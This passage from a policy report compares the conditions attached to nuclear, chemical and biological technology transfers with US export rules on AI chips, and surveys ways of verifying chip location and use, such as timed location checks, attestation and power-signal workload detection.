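Importers have also complained that suppliers change the terms after a sale. In 1977 Canada stopped uranium shipments to Western Europe and Japan until they accepted stricter conditions, and a 1978 American law imposed new demands on existing customers.

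In 1980 the IAEA's board created the Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to all members, to make nuclear trade more predictable on non-proliferation terms that both sides could accept. Importers wanted suppliers to fix their conditions at the outset and change them only by agreement, but the main suppliers wanted to remain free to react to a new nuclear test or a secret plant. The committee never agreed on a set of principles and suspended its work in 1987. A UN conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation also failed to agree on principles that year.

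In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, offered $50 million for an international fuel bank if governments found another $100 million. A country could draw on the bank if a supplier cut off its fuel for political reasons, which would seem to answer the importers' complaint. Many developing countries were suspicious, however, because President Bush had proposed in 2004 that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country without a full-scale working plant. A guaranteed supply of fuel could become an argument that those countries did not need to enrich.

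In November 2009 the IAEA's board approved a fuel reserve in Russia by 23 votes to 8, with Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa among the opponents. A year later it approved the agency's own fuel bank by 28 to 0, with six abstentions, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Under the board's decision, countries using the bank would not give up any right to develop their own fuel cycle, which removed the main objection.

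The IAEA's fuel bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2019 with enough low-enriched uranium for one large reactor core. A buyer must have comprehensive safeguards and no unresolved breach before the IAEA's board, but does not need an Additional Protocol. No country asked for fuel in the first five years. The bank exists for emergencies, so this is not necessarily a failure, but it means nobody has tested whether importers trust the bank enough to do without enrichment plants.

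### Chemical and biological goods

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same ban to all 193 members. The United States and Russia had to destroy their stocks, and every member must declare certain chemical plants and open them to inspectors from a common agency. In practice the equality is imperfect, because American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

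Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from restricting chemical trade with one another in ways incompatible with the treaty. Yet many of the main exporters also belong to the Australia Group, which they formed in 1985 after Iraq used imported chemicals to make poison gas. Group members require licenses to export listed chemicals, pathogens and equipment, even to countries that have joined the convention and accepted its inspections. Iran, whose soldiers Iraq had gassed, became one of the group's most persistent critics.

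In 1992, to help conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention, Australia promised on behalf of the Australia Group that members would review their export controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the convention. The members kept the controls. They argue that they must also avoid helping anyone make chemical weapons, and that they can't be sure of this without checking their exports. Critics say the group is demanding further proof of good faith from countries that have already given the proof they promised.

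The conflict is worse under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. In Article X, member states promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, but the convention has no inspectors. An importer therefore cannot point to a clean inspection when an exporter refuses to sell it a fermenter, which can produce either vaccines or weapons. A proposed verification protocol might have provided for such inspections. Some developing countries wanted it to restrain export controls as well. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because of concerns about those controls, biodefence and trade secrets.

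In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's agenda included compliance and a new mechanism to promote cooperation under Article X, which developing countries especially wanted. In December 2024, members came close to creating this mechanism and another to review advances in science, but could not reach consensus. They were still negotiating in August 2025. Cooperation and verification are on the same agenda partly because many developing countries do not want to accept new checks without something in return.

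### Five explanations for acceptance

Governments might accept a condition because the rules are the same for all, because they helped write them, because a neutral body does the checking, because supply is dependable, or because they want what comes with it. The cases fit these explanations unevenly:

| Condition | Equal rules | Recipients had a say | Neutral inspector | Dependable supply | Wanted benefit | Response |
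|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 182 states |
| Additional Protocol | No | Yes | Yes | No | Slight | 137 of those 182 |
| Chemical weapons inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | 193 states |
| IAEA fuel bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slight | Approved but unused |
| Australia Group licensing | No | No | No | No | Yes | Disputed by many outsiders |
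| India's first Cray | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Accepted, while India built its own |

Equal rules are not essential for states to accept a treaty, since almost every other country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it exempts five nuclear powers. Equal rules do not guarantee acceptance either. Egypt has stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has equal terms, because Israel remains outside the nuclear treaty. Inequality seems to matter more when states are asked to take on further duties. Brazil accepts the 1970 nuclear treaty but cites its unfairness as a reason to refuse any additional obligations.

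Recipient states have more often accepted conditions as legitimate when they had a say in them. Recipients helped write the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, and importing states secured the consent rule in the Cartagena Protocol. India criticised the Australia Group for years before joining in 2018, and it now applies the group's export controls to other states. But the UAE accepted American nuclear terms it had no part in writing, and states that refuse the Additional Protocol were represented in the talks that produced it.

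The clearest evidence for using neutral inspectors comes from countries that have faced both supplier and international inspection. China refused American checks on imported computers, yet it admits international inspectors to its chemical plants. India rejected American operators for its weather computer but later opened its civilian reactors to the IAEA. In both cases, international inspection also came with treaties or trade that the government wanted, so neutrality may not fully explain why they accepted it. Recipients also have to believe that the inspectors are neutral. The Non-Aligned members complain of leaks of confidential safeguards information, and Iran dismisses the IAEA board's finding against it as political.

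Of the explanations for why states accept conditions, dependable supply is the hardest to test because suppliers have rarely offered it. Cheap American fuel helped persuade Sweden to consider reactors that came with inspections, but the early hostility to fuel banks suggests that recipients distrust even guaranteed supply if they think they must give up a right to get it.

In explaining why states accepted IAEA inspection, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich gives most weight to the technical help they received. *Inspectors for Peace*, the Wilson Center's summary of her book, argues that the agency's double task of spreading nuclear technology and policing it, "though apparently contradictory", was pivotal to its legitimacy. For its first decade the IAEA was mainly a scientific and technical body, so many countries knew it as a source of help before it became an inspectorate. GAO's *Nuclear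 Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997) supports this view, finding that most developing countries considered technical aid as important as safeguards and that the main donors took part in the aid program chiefly to keep those countries' support for inspection.

Roehrlich's thesis explains support for the IAEA better than acceptance of any particular duty. Most states have signed an Additional Protocol, even though technical cooperation does not depend on having one and so gives them no direct reason to sign. Buyers of controlled chemicals apply for licences because they want the goods, without conceding that the licensing is fair.

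### Consent or power?

A more sceptical interpretation is that recipients accepted what powerful states could make them accept. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. International investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons, which is what one would expect if the government had never accepted the ban as legitimate.

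The pattern of refusals of the Additional Protocol also partly supports this view. Brazil and Argentina have their own enrichment technology, and Egypt and Saudi Arabia are important American partners. States like these can refuse the protocol with little consequence, while a small country that depends on foreign aid might not risk it. But South Africa and Indonesia could probably have refused too, and both have protocols. Timor-Leste, whose protocol entered into force in 2024, has no nuclear industry for a supplier to threaten and almost nothing to inspect, so its signature is weak evidence of either consent or pressure.

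Recipients had less success in getting the nuclear powers to disarm. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, a critical account, the former IAEA official Rauf (2026) argues that states gave up the bomb in return for disarmament by the five nuclear powers, all of which are now modernising their arsenals. In its closing statement at the 2026 conference, the United States called the agreement "the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Even so, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, which suggests that the treaty does not rest on consent alone. Other countries may stay because it also restrains their neighbours, a benefit they want whether or not the nuclear powers disarm.

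The attacks on Iran cast doubt on that calculation. In June 2025, and again from February 2026, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under comprehensive safeguards. Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's board, but Israel is outside the treaty and the United States is exempt under it from comprehensive inspection. South Africa, supported by Brazil, wanted the conference to record "grave concerns" about the legality of the attacks. Rauf notes that the strikes also caused the IAEA to lose the continuous knowledge of Iran's nuclear material that inspectors had spent years building up.

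## What conditions now apply to AI chips and data centres abroad?

No treaty sets conditions on the trade in AI chips, and no international agency inspects the data centres that run them. Most existing conditions come from the United States, because American companies design most of the chips used to train advanced models. The Biden administration wrote one set of rules for the whole world in January 2025. The Trump administration abandoned them that May and settled terms deal by deal, then issued its own general rules in November 2026.

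### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations" would have received large numbers of chips and access to the most advanced models.

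The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) sets out:

| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and 18 allies, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Most other countries, including Israel, Poland and Singapore | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia |
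| Advanced chips | Almost unrestricted | Licences normally granted up to a cap for each country | Licences normally refused |

A company's headquarters mattered as well as its location, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany did not get German terms.

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000. Each middle-tier country could import up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 such chips.

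Suppose a Polish cloud company had wanted chips totalling 100 million TPP. It would have needed a licence, because the small-order exception covered only 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year. BIS would normally have granted the licence while Poland had room under its cap, and the order would have used about an eighth of that cap. Once Polish buyers had reached the cap, BIS would normally have refused.

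A data centre company could avoid the country cap by becoming a validated end user, a status BIS created in 2007 for trusted foreign sites. Companies from the United States and other top-tier countries could get a single approval to build in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export rules for telling companies where to keep their computing power.

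A middle-tier company could have received approval for one country at a time if its government had reached an arrangement with the United States. It would still have faced a cap, which BIS set to keep these companies' clusters about a year, or one chip generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

### What an approved data centre had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security published 19 numbered paragraphs of duties for an approved data centre. The centre needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system that would bring a response within 15 minutes. Server rooms could not have windows. The company needed a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, as well as hardware and software to detect tampering. Its networks had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an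 accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year.

The company also had to vet everyone with unescorted access, and it could not consider anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. While chips were in transit, it had to track who held them and report any theft within 30 days.

Every February and August, the company had to give BIS a count of its advanced chips at each site, including those it had lost, broken, moved or resold. It also had to keep records for five years, open its records and buildings to American auditors, and tell BIS if it failed to meet a requirement. This resembles nuclear material accountancy, but the auditors worked for the supplier's government, and BIS could not tell from a count of chips what they had been computing.

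Other paragraphs limited what the company could do with the chips. It could not pass them to Chinese companies, or train the most advanced models outside the top-tier countries. Outside those countries, it could still run such models, and could fine-tune them if fine-tuning took no more than a quarter of the original training operations. It also had to make sure nobody used the chips for repression, such as unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data.

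A few duties concerned China's industry more than the imported chips. The company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment, and to report all but the smallest Chinese ownership stakes. If it broke the terms, BIS could withdraw its approval in one country or worldwide.

Even buyers in the top tier had to promise not to resell the chips outside that tier without permission, and not to rent them out to train the most advanced models for companies based elsewhere. The certificate containing these promises appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text. As with most export licences, the promises came from the company rather than its government.

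### Dropped, then revived deal by deal

The rule's main requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and the European Commission had objected to the limits on the others. BIS promised a replacement, which took 18 months to appear. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied.

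The Trump administration applied many of the same controls and customer checks country by country or case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), another law firm's guide. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The government attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to these sales but did not specify them in its announcement.

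Neither Gulf state would have had the highest level of access under the Diffusion Rule, so both probably gained from the change. But under a general rule, every buyer can see what the others must accept. The United States publishes its nuclear cooperation agreements, so the UAE can compare its terms with Saudi Arabia's. With chips, a government cannot easily tell whether its neighbour got a better deal, and outsiders cannot tell whether the terms limit how the buyer uses the chips.

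In January 2026 BIS stopped automatically opposing sales of certain less advanced chips to China and began to review them case by case. Besides the site security, customer screening and remote-access controls described earlier, the exporter had to certify that American buyers would not face a shortage. Its shipments of a chip to China also could not exceed half the volume it sold in the United States. These last two conditions protect American customers and the American lead in computing power, and do not regulate how a Chinese buyer behaves.

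President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to increase sales. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign markets, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The companies must obey export rules and include measures to secure the models, but the order does not require the buying government to accept inspections or safety tests.

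### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could legally rent one in another country. BIS concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein. The Diffusion Rule would have narrowed this gap, but it never came into use.

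The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council ("super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 of the chips in the earlier example. That is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one middle-tier buyer import each year without a licence.

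The Polish company in the earlier example no longer faces a country cap, and it can import chips for European customers without a licence. It can also rent 10 million TPP to a Chinese carmaker. If the carmaker later wants 15 million, the Polish company must get a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster explains that the company cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting the work between two sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they share workloads over a network. BIS will judge each application on its merits.

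The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so a Chinese online retailer can rent any amount of computing power for that purpose. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

A separate licence requirement applies to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, describes these as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. Licence requirements also returned for several older groups of countries,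 including the Gulf states.

The rule also affects governments that have signed no agreement. BIS is watching for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. The United States can therefore penalise a government for failing to police private companies' compliance with American law, whereas in nuclear trade a recipient government that faces penalties for a breach has usually made a promise first.

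The same document formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. The new rule is an interim one, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. The firm also thinks some of the new rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to dispute.

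### Safety, security or safeguards?

The main published conditions have different aims. In this table, limits on use and resale count as safeguards, because checking whether a recipient has kept to them requires a safeguards system.

| Condition | Where it appears | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, alarms, no windows near servers | Diffusion Rule | Security |
| Staff vetting and network defences | Diffusion Rule | Security |
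| Chip count every six months, with audits | Diffusion Rule | Safeguards |
| No chips for Chinese companies | Diffusion Rule | Safeguards |
| No use for repression | Diffusion Rule | Safeguards |
| At most 7 per cent of a company's chips in one middle-tier country | Diffusion Rule | Rivalry |
| No dependence on advanced Chinese chips | Diffusion Rule | Rivalry |
| Customer screening and remote-access controls | 2026 licences for China | Safeguards |
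| Sales to China limited to half of US volume | 2026 licences for China | Rivalry |
| Licence to supply Chinese companies above 12 million TPP | November 2026 rule | Safeguards |
| Reports on chips sent to American-owned companies in five countries | November 2026 rule | Safeguards |

None of these conditions addresses safety in the sense of preventing accidents. The Diffusion Rule's 19 paragraphs do not themselves require operators to test models for dangerous behaviour, be able to shut them down, or report harm they have caused. The closest requirement is to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely, which is mainly about keeping attackers out.

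The ban on repression is the best exception to the pattern, since it concerns what the AI does to people and applies even if no rival state benefits. Some of the security duties also help safety indirectly. A thief who copies a model can strip out the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so protecting the weights reduces misuse. Keeping the most advanced AI training in allied countries would have let friendly governments regulate it, though the rule did not require them to.

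The November rule has less to do with safety than the Diffusion Rule did. BIS justifies it by citing the danger that advanced models will help rival states with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but the rule restricts customers according to where they are headquartered. If a Canadian company trained a dangerous model in Poland without testing it, the rule would not apply. But a data centre would need a licence to rent a Chinese hospital group more than 12 million TPP, even for training a model that reads X-rays.

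One explanation is that BIS is a national security office using export law, which has always been about who gets a technology. Another is that the United States had no general federal requirement for developers to test their models at home, so a duty that applied only abroad would have repeated the inequality that critics of nuclear safeguards attacked in 1956. The Diffusion Rule suggests that BIS was somewhat aware of this problem. It let foreign data centres run advanced models for their customers, and stated that this would change only if "equivalent restrictions" applied to computing inside the United States.

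### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after the United States announced its AI chip rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply. The government also asked Washington to clarify its requirements and planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had an official answer, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

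By 1 December Johari, the minister, was complaining that the rule was unworkable, and he asked parliament how the Americans expected Malaysia to enforce it "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". In AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026), Johari describes asking the United States for a list of the importers. The request came during an investigation into Malaysian companies that were linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre firm, and suspected of diverting chips to China. Malaysia did not object to stopping diversion but lacked the information to do it, much as many countries that joined the Cartagena Protocol lacked the staff to check imported seed.

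*Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. This condition is not in the summary of the November rule, and Anwar presented it as part of continuing negotiations. He said Malaysia would refuse any term that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets, telling parliament, "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold."

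Anwar also said Malaysia would accept the American terms because "we have no other choice" if the country wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. A supplier can get this kind of acceptance through leverage, so it is poor evidence that Malaysia considers the condition fair. Anwar's distinction resembles the one that many states draw over nuclear inspections: a supplier may set terms for what it supplies, in this case American investment, but should not use them to control the rest of the recipient's economy.

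Singapore was more accommodating. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reported that a government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" that did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks on companies in Singapore. The government had already helped with such a check in June 2025, when BIS visited Megaspeed to examine its goods, documents and compliance. China had refused comparable American checks in the 1990s.

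Despite the offer, Wong maintained that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it would take "clear and firm" action against businesses that used Singapore to evade them. Singapore also gave up relatively little by making the offer. According to 2025 figures in Tham (2026), *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there and most never entered the country. Wong thought Singapore could manage losing that trade and was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres at home.

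In return, Singapore wanted dependable supply. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). On 17 November, Teo and the head of BIS agreed to work on practical arrangements for such access. If they succeed, Singapore will have accepted inspection in exchange for supply, as many buyers of nuclear technology did, but the inspectors will come from the supplier's government.

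### What China offers

China has made most of its offers of AI cooperation through the United Nations and its own conferences. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, and China announced a training plan that September. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government published an action plan that included help for developing countries with digital infrastructure. Chinese companies also release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download without a government licence.

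These declarations call for testing and risk assessment as goals for every government, not as terms of delivery. They do not ask recipients to admit inspectors, count their equipment or turn away customers from a rival country. The clearest duty falls on the supplier. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls on those who provide AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. The Cartagena Protocol likewise requires exporters to follow the importing country's decision, but it backs this with a consent procedure, which China's initiative lacks.

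A public declaration may not show all the terms in a buyer's contract. A country that relies on a Chinese company to maintain its data centre gives that company some leverage, even without a written condition. China also attaches conditions to other exports. For example, it licenses some rare earths and asks foreign buyers to state how they will use them. Anwar seemed to expect that Chinese investors might eventually set terms like the American ones, and told parliament that this would be a matter for the companies, not the government.

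## Could conditions on shared compute be verified and enforced?

When Malaysia complained that it did not know who was importing advanced chips, it lacked a count, the most basic part of any safeguards system. IAEA inspectors count nuclear material, confirm where it is, monitor how plants use it and try to detect any diversion before anyone can build a bomb. If they find one, suppliers can cut off fuel. Counting and locating AI chips is already practical on a limited scale, but it is much harder to find out what owners do with the chips or to stop owners who break the terms.

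### Counting chips and adding up their speed

By Nvidia's published specifications, an H100 chip performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP = speed × bit length) is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The November 2026 rule's threshold for serving Chinese companies is 12,000,000 TPP, which 758 H100s would cross. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them would cross the threshold. That many chips would fit in 42 servers with eight chips each.

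Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese carmaker 500 H100s in each of two cities. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, well under the threshold. But if a fast network joins the sites, the carmaker can train one model on all 1,000 chips, which together provide 15.8 million TPP. The rule counts linked data centres together because otherwise a company could stay under any threshold by splitting its chips among smaller buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

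The carmaker could also rent 700 chips from each of two unrelated companies, neither of which would know about the other's rental. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chips that records each change of owner. To catch the carmaker, the registry would also have to list who rents the chips. Listing owners already reveals how much computing power each company has, which competitors would like to know, and listing renters would reveal each company's customers too.

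Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this verification by letting customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American auditors. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about three times the number the United States allowed G42 to buy in November 2025. The software was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require it for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

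### Checking where the chips are

An inspector can visit a data centre and compare the chips' serial numbers with the register. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers such visits effective but too costly for routine use. Video inspections are cheaper, but an operator could stage them or fake the footage with AI. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar favours checks that exporters or accredited auditors could carry out. No accreditation system for these auditors exists yet.

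A cheaper method uses the speed of light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. The delay gives the greatest distance the chip could be from the server:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal from a server in Singapore makes the round trip to a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

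The server also has to verify that the right chip answered. Someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key that identifies it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by features of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gave an early estimate of under $1 million to set up a software system and run it for several years. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen call the cost "feasible but non-trivial" in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They recommend timed messages backed by physical inspections, and expect the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also think its shortcomings have received too little attention.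 For example, chips in a lorry or warehouse cannot reply, so smugglers can divert them before anyone switches them on.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia's announcement that November makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

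A timed reply reveals a chip's approximate location but nothing about the owner's data or programs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that any mandatory location feature gives attackers a new way in. Supporters respond in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require a kill switch or any feature that hinders the chip. Foreign buyers may still worry that a later law could require such features.

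### Observing what the chips do

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Inspectors at a data centre would find "no physical traces distinguishing between permitted and prohibited computations", according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). They would have to rely on records, signed reports from the chips, or outside sensors.

Billing records are the easiest evidence to get because cloud companies already log which customer used how many chips and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical mechanisms by readiness and counts these records among the few that regulators could use now. The records do not show what programs a customer ran, and they do not cover companies that run their own chips.

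Remote attestation is a signed report from the chip about what it is running. In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the chip measures its own configuration and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia's server compares the measurements with the expected values, daily or on request, and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia offers this for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older H100. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software, but it doesn't show what the customer's program does. Fleet Intelligence also reports how busy the chip is and how much power it draws, but an operator who controls the machine could forge these readings.

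A sensor outside the chip avoids the forgery problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a magnetic probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models and performed 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier using only these recordings distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

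Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, which rose to at least 98 per cent with an extra rule. These are good results for a single chip, but a large data centre would need many probes and probably inspectors on site all the time. The recipient would also have reason to worry about what the probes reveal, since other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights.

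False alarms are also a problem, especially for meters that record power more coarsely. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), all five test loads that involved no training scored as training, including regular bursts of requests to a finished model. An inspectorate that accused a government on this evidence would soon lose that government's trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores a narrower use, checking whether a chip's current matches the work its operator has declared.

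Declarations also make it possible to account for how compute is used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how the operator would list its large workloads and a verifier would re-run parts of them in a data centre both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The verifier would see a lot, including code and data, unless the trusted centre kept them confidential.

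The carmaker's 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 680,000 of them, 40,000 remain unexplained. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that speed, so the unexplained hours could hide about 6 × 10²² operations. That is under 1 per cent of 10²⁵, the training threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same share of unexplained hours could hide more than half of 10²⁵ operations in one month. IAEA inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium reprocessing plants.

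No agency has yet put such a system into practice. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) outline six ways to check large-scale AI work. They expect operators to be able to get around the three technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need less preparation and could also help find undeclared data centres, which records and sensors would miss just as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme.

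Ansari argues that the checks do not have to be impossible to defeat. Sensors and signed reports could work like an IAEA seal if tampering left evidence that the agreement treated as grounds for an inspection.

### Detecting a breach in time

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month. For a training run, the time available depends on the number of chips:

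time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each × share of speed achieved).

At 40 per cent of full speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take:

| H100s | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| 758 | About 13 months |
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days |

The six-monthly chip counts in the abandoned Diffusion Rule might have revealed missing chips, but a large cluster could finish many forbidden training runs between two reports, so it would need continuous monitoring. Removing the chips after a run would not remove the model it produced.

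### Cutting off access

Chips run for years after delivery, so engineers have proposed building in limits that would restore some of the supplier's leverage. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless its owner periodically renewed its licence. A "fixed set" design would restrict which other chips it could connect to, to prevent anyone from assembling a large cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that could confirm claims about the chip's work without exposing the details, or enforce agreed limits on that work.

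The circuits need not take up much space. Ansari describes one proposal for 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, or about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Time is the greater obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If chipmakers had begun at the end of 2026, such chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034, and the chips sold in the meantime would lack the limits.

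Renting avoids the wait. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government's AI export programme include cloud services run by American companies, because direct sales "surrender both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders". That is a little too strong if location checks work, but the difference in leverage is large:

| | Chips sold to the recipient | Supplier-run centre in the recipient's country | Computing rented from abroad |
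|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the supplier can withdraw access | Over years, by refusing new chips | At once, unless the host government seizes the site | At once |
| What the supplier can see | Little without extra monitoring | Customers' identities and basic usage | Customers' identities and basic usage |
| What the recipient gives up | Some privacy, if monitoring applies | Control over operations and continued access | The same, and legal control over the site |

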